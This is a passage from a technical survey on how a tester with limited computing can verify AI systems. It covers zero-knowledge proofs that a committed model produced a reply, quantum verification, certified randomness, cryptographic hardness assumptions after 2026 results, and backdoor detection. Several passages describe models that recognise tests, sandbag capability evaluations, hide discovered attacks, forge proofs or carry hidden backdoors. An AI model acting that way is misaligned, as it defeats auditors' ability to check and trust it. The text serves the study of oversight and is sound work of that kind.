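A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company cannot tell which model wrote the reply. The company could publish a commitment to its model's weights, such as the root of a hash tree, and attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it from that prompt. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal nothing else about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents this as a defence against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and against attackers who tamper with the output. It also says that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

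Most of these systems apply sumcheck to the network's matrix products instead of writing out a full probabilistically checkable proof. They use a commitment for the last step, where the verifier needs one value of a polynomial that is too large for the verifier to evaluate. They use lookup tables for functions such as exponentials. The network first has to be rewritten in whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and the order of operations.

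The proof must also rule out errors from modular arithmetic. Modulo 101, 60 + 60 is 19, so a system without safeguards would let a prover pass off 19 as the sum. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime modulus of about two billion and bounds every intermediate value so that no sum can wrap around.

*DiFR* (November 2025) called such proofs impractical for language models, citing the zkLLM system, which needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, measured an even larger relative overhead for a small model. The zkGPT system took 147.7 seconds to prove that GPT-2 had processed 64 tokens, on a 192-core server that could run the model itself in 0.095 seconds. Their own system splits the proof into 12 linked parts and proves them in parallel. Solberg's Sable handles a much larger model on a single GPU.

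| System | Work proved | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, one run | 388 s | 2.4 s | 183 kB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 148 s | 0.33 s | 109 kB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 31 s | 0.27 s | 269 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | 135 MiB |

The largest model covered by these proofs so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve can prove about 111 of the model's tokens per second on one GPU, or one window of 1,024 tokens every nine seconds, with proofs of about 18.8 megabytes.

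Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a request as to compute it, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve has an overhead of 71 to 93 times relative to processing the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times among published systems that report a baseline.

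By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after the window of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling of tokens and the decision to stop. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

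The tester saves less computing than the theory might suggest. For GPT-2, checking the proof took about three times as long as running the model on the same server. Sable's verifier takes 19 seconds on one processor core, while running the 32-billion-parameter model on that core would take at least several minutes, but anyone with the weights and a suitable GPU could rerun the request in about two seconds. For now, these proofs are most useful to testers who lack the weights or the hardware.

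Song also objects that these proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, not the version that companies serve. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the usual version at only 86% of positions in a standard test text. Solberg intends companies to serve the whole-number version, but then evaluators would need to test that version too.

Song's alternative leaves the served model unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. By default, it takes 105 samples from each of three pools. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad half with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts under Fiat–Shamir escapes detection only with probability 2⁻⁴¹. But the default settings would not guarantee catching a provider who skips just under half of the computation in every reply, or replaces just under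 half of the tokens. Lowering the tolerance from half to 10% takes 691 samples per pool. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers and has scaled to Llama-2-70B, though only in a single run.

Even a complete proof establishes only which computation produced the reply, not whether the reply is true or the model is benign. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data, and Song excludes the truth of anything the model reads from outside tools. A model with a hidden backdoor would produce valid proofs for both its ordinary and its harmful replies.

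The proofs can still connect an audit to the model's later use. The audit protocol of Couteau and colleagues assumes that the developer does not change the model during the audit. If the auditor records a commitment to the weights, customers can later check that their replies come from those weights. This would expose a developer who swapped models after the audit, but not a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour.

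### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

The best-studied case of a weak tester and a stronger machine is an ordinary computer that checks a quantum one. Shamir's protocol can in principle check any efficient quantum computation, but its honest prover would need far more power than a quantum computer has. In 2004 Daniel Gottesman asked whether a quantum computer could itself prove its results to an ordinary verifier. Answers before 2018 gave the verifier a small quantum device or used two separated quantum provers. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gives a protocol that needs only one untrusted quantum prover and an entirely ordinary verifier, under a hardness assumption.

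A quantum bit (qubit) can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A standard measurement gives 0 or 1, while a Hadamard measurement gives information about how the two parts combine. Researchers already knew that a verifier who could make both measurements herself could check any efficient quantum computation. The prover prepares qubits that encode the whole computation, and the verifier measures them to check for violated conditions. Mahadev's protocol makes the untrusted prover perform these measurements honestly instead. For a single qubit and a Hadamard measurement, it works roughly as follows.

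1. The verifier sends a function for which every output y comes from exactly two inputs, x₀ and x₁. She keeps a trapdoor, a secret that lets her find both inputs from y. The prover cannot find both.
2. The prover applies the function to a quantum combination of all the inputs, linked to its qubit, and measures the output. It sends the result, y. Its qubit is now tied to x₀ and x₁, which commits it to a particular state.
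3. The verifier chooses at random between a test and the real measurement. In a test, the prover must return one of the two inputs, and she checks that it gives y.
4. In the real measurement, the prover returns a bit and a string d. The verifier finds the positions where x₀ and x₁ differ and counts how many of them have a 1 in d. If the count is odd, she flips the prover's bit.

Suppose x₀ is 101 and x₁ is 011, which differ in the first two positions. If d is 100, the verifier flips the bit, and if d is 001, she leaves it alone. A prover that does not know both inputs cannot predict whether she will flip its bit, so it cannot steer the result. When the verifier wants a standard measurement, she sends a different kind of function, with only one input for each output, and uses her trapdoor to read the qubit's value from y. The prover cannot feasibly tell the two kinds of function apart, so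 it does not know which measurement she wants.

All of this assumes that no efficient quantum computer can solve a problem called learning with errors. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) describes it as solving a system of noisy linear equations. Suppose the secret numbers s₁ and s₂ are 3 and 5, and the arithmetic is modulo 17. The exact equation is 2s₁ + 4s₂ = 9, but the solver sees a slightly wrong version, such as 2s₁ + 4s₂ = 10. School algebra quickly solves exact equations, but small errors make the problem very hard when there are hundreds of unknowns.

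The quantum computer may be far more powerful than the verifier at other tasks, as long as it cannot solve this problem. If it could, it might find both x₀ and x₁ and fake its measurements. Some of the post-quantum standards that Anthropic and OpenAI described as unaffected by their December 2026 findings rely on related problems.

Mahadev's protocol takes four messages. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) reduces these to a single message from the prover after a setup phase. However, *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) identifies an obstacle to basing non-interactive versions on standard kinds of hardness assumption.

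### Certified randomness

A deadline can also limit a prover. Suppose a lottery buys random bits from a company over the internet. The company could send the output of a pseudorandom generator whose seed it knows, and an efficient tester could not tell the difference. In 2023 Scott Aaronson and Shih-Han Hung proposed requiring the company to complete a task faster than any computer but a quantum one could. A quantum computer's answers to that task are unavoidably random.

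*Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports an experiment using a version of this protocol. The researchers sent randomly generated circuits to Quantinuum's 56-qubit computer. The computer had to run each circuit and return a 56-bit string, taking no more than 2.2 seconds per string on average. It averaged 2.15 seconds over 30,010 valid strings.

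The testers then chose 1,522 strings at random and calculated, for each one, the probability p that an ideal quantum computer would have produced it. The score is the average of 2⁵⁶ × p, minus 1. An ideal device scores about 1, and strings unrelated to the circuits score about 0. The pass mark was 0.3, and the real computer, which makes many errors, scored 0.32.

A cheating company could try to simulate the circuits on a supercomputer, but Frontier, the world's most powerful when Liu and colleagues ran the experiment, would need about 100 seconds for each one. With the best known method, the score from a partial simulation is proportional to the work done, so Frontier could reach only about 0.02 in 2.2 seconds, and four Frontiers about 0.09. Liu and colleagues calculated that a company with four Frontiers would have to obtain at least 1,297 of the 30,010 strings from a real quantum computer,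 except with a probability of about one in a million. They certified 71,313 bits of entropy, which measures how many unpredictable bits can be extracted from the strings. If the company had six Frontiers, the certified amount at the same level of risk would fall to roughly zero.

The testers used four supercomputers to check 1,522 circuits, which took the equivalent of about 42 hours on the whole of Frontier. That was about 11 times as much computing per circuit as four Frontiers could do in the 2.2 seconds the deadline allowed. But the company did not know which 5% of the strings the testers would check, so a cheater would have had to work on all of them. Four Frontiers could have done about 73 Frontier-hours of work over the whole run, more than the testers' 42. The test therefore depended on the secrecy of the sample as well as on the deadline.

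The deadline also means that a faster computer built later cannot help anyone cheat in a test that has already ended, whereas it might be able to forge a new proof for an old hash-tree commitment.

The guarantee covers only a company that either runs the quantum computer honestly or uses the best simulation method known at the time. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues that nobody can yet trust randomness certified this way, because the claims extrapolate from small circuits to large ones and the results may come from an ordinary computer. The extrapolation objection has little force here, since the testers calculated the probabilities for full-size circuits, but a secret and much faster simulation method would still let an ordinary computer pass the test. Until *Ideal random quantum circuits pass the LXEB test* (2026), nobody had proved that even a perfect quantum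 computer would pass this kind of scoring (completeness).

*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) notes that checking this kind of protocol takes exponential computation, so larger quantum computers could soon make checking infeasible for any tester. Other protocols, based on learning with errors, take only polynomial computation to check. The verifier has a trapdoor for the problems she sets, so she can check the answers without simulating the quantum computer.

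## The hardness assumptions behind these guarantees

Certified randomness is one of many guarantees that depend on a statement nobody has proved, though several others need no such statement.

| Assumption | Results that need it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sandroni's theorem, Freivalds' check, Nisan's low-memory generator, outcome-indistinguishable forecasts, sumcheck, IP = PSPACE, MIP = NEXP, the debate theorems | Proved |
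| One-way functions exist | Cryptographic pseudorandom generators | Unproved, and false if P = NP |
| Hash collisions are infeasible to find | Kilian's and Micali's short arguments, refereed delegation | Unproved, with no published practical attack on SHA-256 |
| Factoring or discrete logarithms are hard | The factoring test for forecasters, the Blum–Micali generator | Unproved, with undisclosed weaknesses in some current cryptography |
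| Learning with errors, a lattice problem, is hard for quantum computers | Mahadev's protocol | Unproved, with a new quantum attack on structured lattices only |
| Some functions need large Boolean circuits | The Nisan–Wigderson generator | Unproved |
| Counting k-node cliques takes a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to k | The lower bound on predictors that testers can query | Unproved, and without its main support since October |
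| Random quantum circuits are slow to simulate | The certified-randomness experiment | Unproved |

Results in the first row can still depend on other kinds of conditions, such as the provers being unable to communicate or the judge answering correctly.

The existence of one-way functions is the weakest of the cryptographic assumptions, because each assumption in the next three rows implies it. A fast factoring algorithm would not affect generators built from hash functions. If no one-way functions existed, the assumptions in all four rows would be false.

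### What a reduction carries over

Most of these guarantees come from a reduction, a method for turning any successful forger into a solver for some hard problem. In the factoring test, the forger's forecasts reveal the factors after enough attempts, so no such forger can exist if nobody can factor.

The recipe requires many forecasts, which weakens the guarantee at concrete sizes. The two factors of a 600-digit number have about 2,000 binary digits in total, and a forger that passes 95% of the time yields them after about 21 attempts on average, or roughly 42,000 forecasts. If factoring the number takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the reduction shows only that a forecast must take more than 2⁸⁴ steps on average.

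If somebody breaks the assumption, the guarantee is lost, because the reduction then proves only that a forger could do something people can already do. That does not prove that a forger exists. In the factoring test one would exist, since anyone who can factor m can predict the remaining digits with certainty. This is less clear for the Blum–Micali generator. A fast method for discrete logarithms would make its security proof useless, but an attacker who sees only the output bits has no state to apply the method to. In Kilian's argument, a single collision between two meaningless strings would not help a cheating prover, who needs pairs of inputs that open the same entry of the list as both 0 and 1.

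### P versus NP

All the cryptographic assumptions in the table require P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that P ≠ NP would not be enough by itself. It means only that every efficient method fails on some inputs, which might be rare or hard to find. Even if hard problems were easy to generate, cryptography would need a way to generate them together with their solutions, as multiplying two primes does. Russell Impagliazzo described these possibilities in 1995 as five different worlds, and nobody knows which one is ours.

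Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by person or machine. Aaronson wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after an unexpected algorithm appeared in October, then rose to 96% after an unexpected lower bound in November.

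A proof that P = NP might not help a forger, because the efficient method might take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on an input of size n. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

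The October algorithm solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has at most three variables, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true". The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that the worst cases take at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still hold if 3-SAT took, say, 2^√n steps.

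ETH is false. OpenAI announced a refutation found by its model on 26 October 2026, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports that Anthropic has published one too. According to Aaronson (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). Cook also quotes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali, which, for every ε > 0, solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Both the power and the constant in that polynomial depend on ε, so a smaller ε may come with a much larger multiplier.

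The formula is very misleading about what the algorithm can do. For 256 variables, trying every assignment takes 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A branching method that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2¹⁷⁸, ignoring smaller factors. If we read OpenAI's bound as 2^(n/√log₂ n), it gives about 2⁹⁰ steps, which would be a very large improvement.

The new algorithm would do no better than trying every assignment on any input a computer could store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's parameters to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the original paper's main text is an exhaustive search below 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

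Later versions may have smaller thresholds, but Fortnow predicts that none will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning (Fortnow and Gasarch, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). Practical 3-SAT solvers use this method, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it.

Szeider notes that a theorem that assumed ETH now has a false premise. Its conclusion may still be true, but it needs another proof. The only result in the table affected is the lower bound by Dwork and colleagues on predictors that testers can query. Their assumption about counting cliques was credible mainly because ETH implied it. The refutation does not by itself provide a fast way to count cliques of a fixed size, so their bound may well still hold.

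The refutation also slightly weakens the case that statistically sound proofs must be long. Goldreich and Håstad's theorem implies that if a statistically sound proof uses b bits of conversation, someone could settle the claim alone in a number of steps roughly exponential in b. For 3-SAT with n = 1,000,000 variables, a conversation of n/√log₂ n bits, or about 220,000, would no longer be surprising. A conversation of √n bits, or 1,000, would still imply an algorithm far faster than the new one.

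### Two conjectures that became theorems

The other recent results concern hardness that researchers had long suspected. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is now a theorem. It is about large sets of equations such as x − y = 3 modulo 101, in which each value of x allows exactly one value of y. If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find, because guessing the value of one variable determines the values of all those connected to it. The theorem covers sets in which some equations must fail. For a large enough modulus, it is as hard as any problem in NP to tell sets where 99% of the equations can hold from sets where at most 1% can. This hardness still depends on P ≠ NP, and none of the guarantees in the table relies on the theorem.

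VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. It compares two functions of a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both functions have many more terms, but they still differ only in their minus signs. The minus signs make the determinant easy to compute by elimination. The best known methods for computing the permanent, which can count the ways to assign n workers to n jobs they are qualified for, take about 2ⁿ steps.

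Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit, built from additions and multiplications, computes the permanent of an n × n matrix. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) on the circuit's size, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's bound has the same form, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds hold over every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant.

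Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but only slightly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, Anthropic's bound would reach n³ only at n = 2²⁷, or about 134 million rows.

Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so the theorem gives neither a lower bound for Boolean circuits nor the assumption behind the Nisan–Wigderson generator. In Fortnow and Gasarch's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow illustrates the difference by asking whether a circuit ever outputs a nonzero value. For simple Boolean circuits, answering this is as hard as any problem in NP. For algebraic circuits of polynomial size and degree, a tester can evaluate the circuit at a random point, which works for the same reason that sumcheck does.

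The new bounds also have a consequence for that random test, known as polynomial identity testing. Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved in 2004 that if the permanent needs algebraic circuits of more than polynomial size, a deterministic method can test low-degree polynomials in subexponential time. This method needs no coin flips but is much slower, and bounds as weak as the new ones do not give a polynomial-time test through their theorem. As with the proof that L = BPL, a tester who faces a prover would still need random questions.

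### The lattice attack

Mathematical results about 3-SAT and the permanent do not affect practical cryptography. Two sets of findings from late 2026 are more relevant to it, and one concerns lattices.

In the unstructured version of learning with errors, every coefficient in the noisy equations is random. Structured versions reuse coefficients to save space, so a row such as 2s₁ − 4s₂ always comes with 4s₁ + 2s₂. The unknowns are grouped into blocks. The number of unknowns in each block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks is the rank, k. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both use structured lattices. Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

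On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. A group of outside cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier, and their paper, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected.

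Here, too, the formula is a poor guide to real sizes, because it leaves out the rank and all the constants. For the standards' n = 256, it gives 256 to the power log₂ 256, or 2⁶⁴ operations, which a large organisation could manage on ordinary computers. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new algorithm. The older attacks would take vastly less work than that, and they are already infeasible. The new algorithm's advantage also appears as n grows, while the standards gain security by raising k and keeping n at 256.

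CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, but it is unclear whether any will reduce the computation needed at the sizes in use. Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation that a higher rank requires.

Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices, which Mahadev's protocol uses. However, CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of ETH. The refutation, a result about 3-SAT, therefore already affects cryptography, though so far only asymptotically.

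### The undisclosed weaknesses

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies say their researchers found them separately, that they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

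The US government had made the matter public three days earlier. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat".

Neither notice names an algorithm. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the accompanying guidance lists several widely used methods to remove, but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. The guidance suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap and leaves the lattice standards unchanged. Tsai quotes Valsorda, who infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda reasons that a quantum attack would be a significant threat only with much better quantum hardware, which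 the notice does not mention.

Aaronson had expected something like this. On 25 November he wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were holding back major cryptographic findings. Two days later he wrote that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed, though he said he had no specific information about which systems were at risk. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, argued in early December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She seems right, so a tester cannot assume that only the companies know of such findings.

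### When the prover is the best codebreaker

Until recently, a tester could trust a hardness assumption because human experts had failed to break it for decades. That record is much weaker evidence that the assumption will hold against a prover that is an AI system, or a company that owns one, if AI systems are now the best at finding attacks.

Suppose a company uses a proof system based on elliptic curves to prove to an auditor that its replies come from an approved model. If the company's unreleased model has found a fast attack on those curves, the company can forge a proof for replies from a different model. The auditor would not notice, because the forged proof passes the same checks as a genuine one. Even in Kilian's argument, a collision is visible only if the prover opens the same entry in two different ways, and a single forged proof opens each entry once.

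She might also learn of the attack late or never. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings promptly to the government, and they had good reasons not to publish them. But they date the findings only to "recent months", so an auditor who relied on an affected system in 2026 cannot tell which of her checks took place after forgery became possible. If a model found an attack by itself and did not report it, even its developer would not know. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but a model could deliberately underperform on those tests.

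Even a small doubt of this kind outweighs the error probabilities quoted for proof systems. A forged proof may be accepted with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ as long as the assumption holds. But if there is a 1% chance that the prover has broken the assumption, the auditor's protection against a dishonest prover is only about 99%, and further rounds of checking will not improve it.

### Relying less on hardness

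Statistically sound protocols such as sumcheck and Freivalds' check don't rely on hardness assumptions. The tester has to ask her questions live, because the Fiat–Shamir method would make soundness depend on a hash function. Her questions must also come from physical randomness. If she uses a pseudorandom generator that the prover can break, the prover can predict her questions and prepare false answers.

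The greater difficulty is that she usually needs the data, because at the end of sumcheck she evaluates a polynomial herself. For a neural network, that requires the weights. She could use a short commitment instead of the weights, but this brings back a hardness assumption. Many different lists have the same 32-byte root, so a prover with unlimited computing power could always switch between them. A commitment that ruled this out would have to be about as long as the list, which is 137 gigabytes in the example from Kilian's construction.

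If a commitment is unavoidable, the tester can choose one based on a hash function. Hash functions such as SHA-256 have little of the algebraic structure that attacks on factoring and structured lattices exploit. Kilian's argument requires no assumption beyond the security of the hash function. Replacing 256-bit hashes with 512-bit ones increases the work of the best general collision search from about 2¹²⁸ attempts to 2²⁵⁶, while the openings in the earlier example grow only from about 770 kilobytes to 1.5 megabytes. This larger margin would protect against gradual improvements in attacks, but not against the discovery of a fundamental flaw.

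CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace any one of them quickly. An auditor could similarly ask for two proofs of the same claim, one based on hashes and one on unstructured lattices. If the prover had a 5% chance of having broken each, and the breaks were independent, it would have a 0.25% chance of being able to forge both proofs. The breaks are unlikely to be independent, though, because a system good enough to break one is more likely to break the other.

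A deadline protects against slow attacks. In Kilian's argument the verifier chooses the hash function, so she can pick a new one each time and demand the proof soon afterwards. An attack that takes a week would then come too late, whereas a prover could spend years preparing against a fixed function. But the deadline must also give an honest prover enough time. An honest Sable proof can take a minute and a half, so a deadline that allows for it could not stop an attack that takes a minute. A company with a large data centre could also speed up a slower attack by running it on many machines, so the tester would need to know how much hardware the company has.

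## Inspecting a model's internals with limited computing

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a reply, but not how those weights would respond to a different prompt. A tester who holds the weights can run the model on any prompt and examine how it produces each answer. This examination matters because behaviour alone can be inconclusive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states formally that test results can confirm a hypothesis about a model only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same results. For example, a model whose hidden behaviour is triggered only by a signature that no test contains produces the same transcripts as a harmless model. The two models' weights must differ, since they compute different functions, but finding the relevant difference may take more computing than the tester has.

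### Questions about every input

Many safety questions are about all possible inputs, such as whether any prompt makes a model delete files. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, so the tester cannot try them all. She would need a faster way to get the answer by analyzing the weights, and there is good reason to think that no such method works in general.

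Checking whether any input makes a neural network produce a given output can be hard, because a network can encode a logical formula. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − x gives "not x". Combining such units can produce a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a given formula. A method for always determining whether some input makes a network output 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is as hard as any problem in NP. It adds that such results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

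No amount of computing would let an evaluator verify the safety of every program if programs can use unlimited time and memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether its behaviour belongs to some set of safe behaviours. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no such algorithm exists unless the set contains every behaviour or none. Suppose a program runs another program, M, and does something unsafe once M stops. If running forever counts as safe, the first program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A universal verifier could therefore tell whether any program will stop, which no algorithm can do.

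Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but that program may differ from one verifier to the next, so the theorem reveals very little about a particular model. For example, a model whose last layer can only output "approve" or "reject" will never print a password, and anyone can easily verify that.

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* for a limit that would hold however much computing the tester had. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string x. The theorem is that a fixed set of sound axioms cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it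 found a proof of such a statement, then print x. For n = 1,000,000, the program would need about 20 bits to store n and a fixed number for the search, so x's complexity would be below n, contradicting the statement.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. The axioms cannot prove that x is complex, but a safety tester does not need to know that. If the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, a program can read the speed from x and confirm compliance, however complex the rest of x is. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each decision, which would be impossible if complex cases had no such proofs.

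### Detecting a planted change

Checking one input at a time can be easier. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can tell that a given input triggers a planted change, or backdoor. It defines a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class.
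2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the class, f*, which must disagree with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which. She gets a full description of the function.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger x*. Otherwise it could pick an f that already had a backdoor at x* and produce f* by removing that backdoor, and the defender could not tell the altered function from the original.

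Suppose the class consists of rules that approve a loan if the applicant's income is above some threshold. To change the verdict on a random applicant, the attacker has to move the threshold past that person's income. The attacker may do this only if at most a fraction ε of applicants have incomes between the original threshold and that person's income. This happens with probability at most about 2ε, so the attack almost always fails when ε is small.

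For a general class of functions, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The loan rules have d = 1, because no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best defender with unlimited computing errs with probability proportional to dε, up to the 50% error rate of guessing.

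She tries to predict what the original function would have answered on the suspect input. She draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and bases her prediction on the function's answers to them. A sample this small contains no altered input at least 80% of the time. She repeats the prediction with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, she reports a backdoor. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, she is right at least about 99.8% of the time.

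This strategy doesn't require looking inside the function, so for a defender with unlimited computing, reading the weights reduces the worst-case error by no more than a constant factor. She also can't do much if the VC dimension d is large, because the attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and change one answer, and the new pattern is as ordinary as the old one. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least proportional to its number of weights. For a model with a trillion weights, the theorem therefore guarantees little unless the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a trillion.

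The unlimited defender's method of prediction can take exponential time. An efficient defender can use the same strategy if an efficient method can learn the class from random examples and ε is small enough. She can sometimes succeed even where learning is infeasible, because here the description of the function does help. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a class of random functions, each with one answer overridden. Nobody can predict a random function from examples, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspect input is the overridden one. For richer classes she may have no good strategy, since cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, there are altered models and disguised inputs that no efficient check can recognise.

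Decision trees are a more natural case. A tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender only has to count the bits checked. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches any leaf that deep at most 0.1% of the time. If both the original tree and the altered one checked fewer than 20 bits of the trigger, fewer than 40 bits would fix both answers. The trees would then disagree on every input that shared those bits, which is more than the fraction ε allowed in the game. The original tree almost always checks fewer than 20 bits of a random trigger, so the altered tree must then check at least 20. The defender can flag any input for which it does, in no more time than it takes to run the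 tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer. Extending it is difficult. For example, looking for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs can miss backdoors in logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor in which every gate receives each possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs to the formula.

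This work was motivated by deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. The theorems do not directly apply to that case, because nobody picks the trigger at random. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did the work, hoped to develop mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag answers that a model reached in an abnormal way. Mark Xu discussed the idea with Filan (2023). By June 2026 it was mostly on hold, according to Winer in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, and nobody had turned it into a precise conjecture. In 2024, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues instead proposed defenders that correct a suspect answer without deciding whether anyone tampered with the model, but the method covers only functions close to linear functions or polynomials.

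### The no-coincidence conjecture

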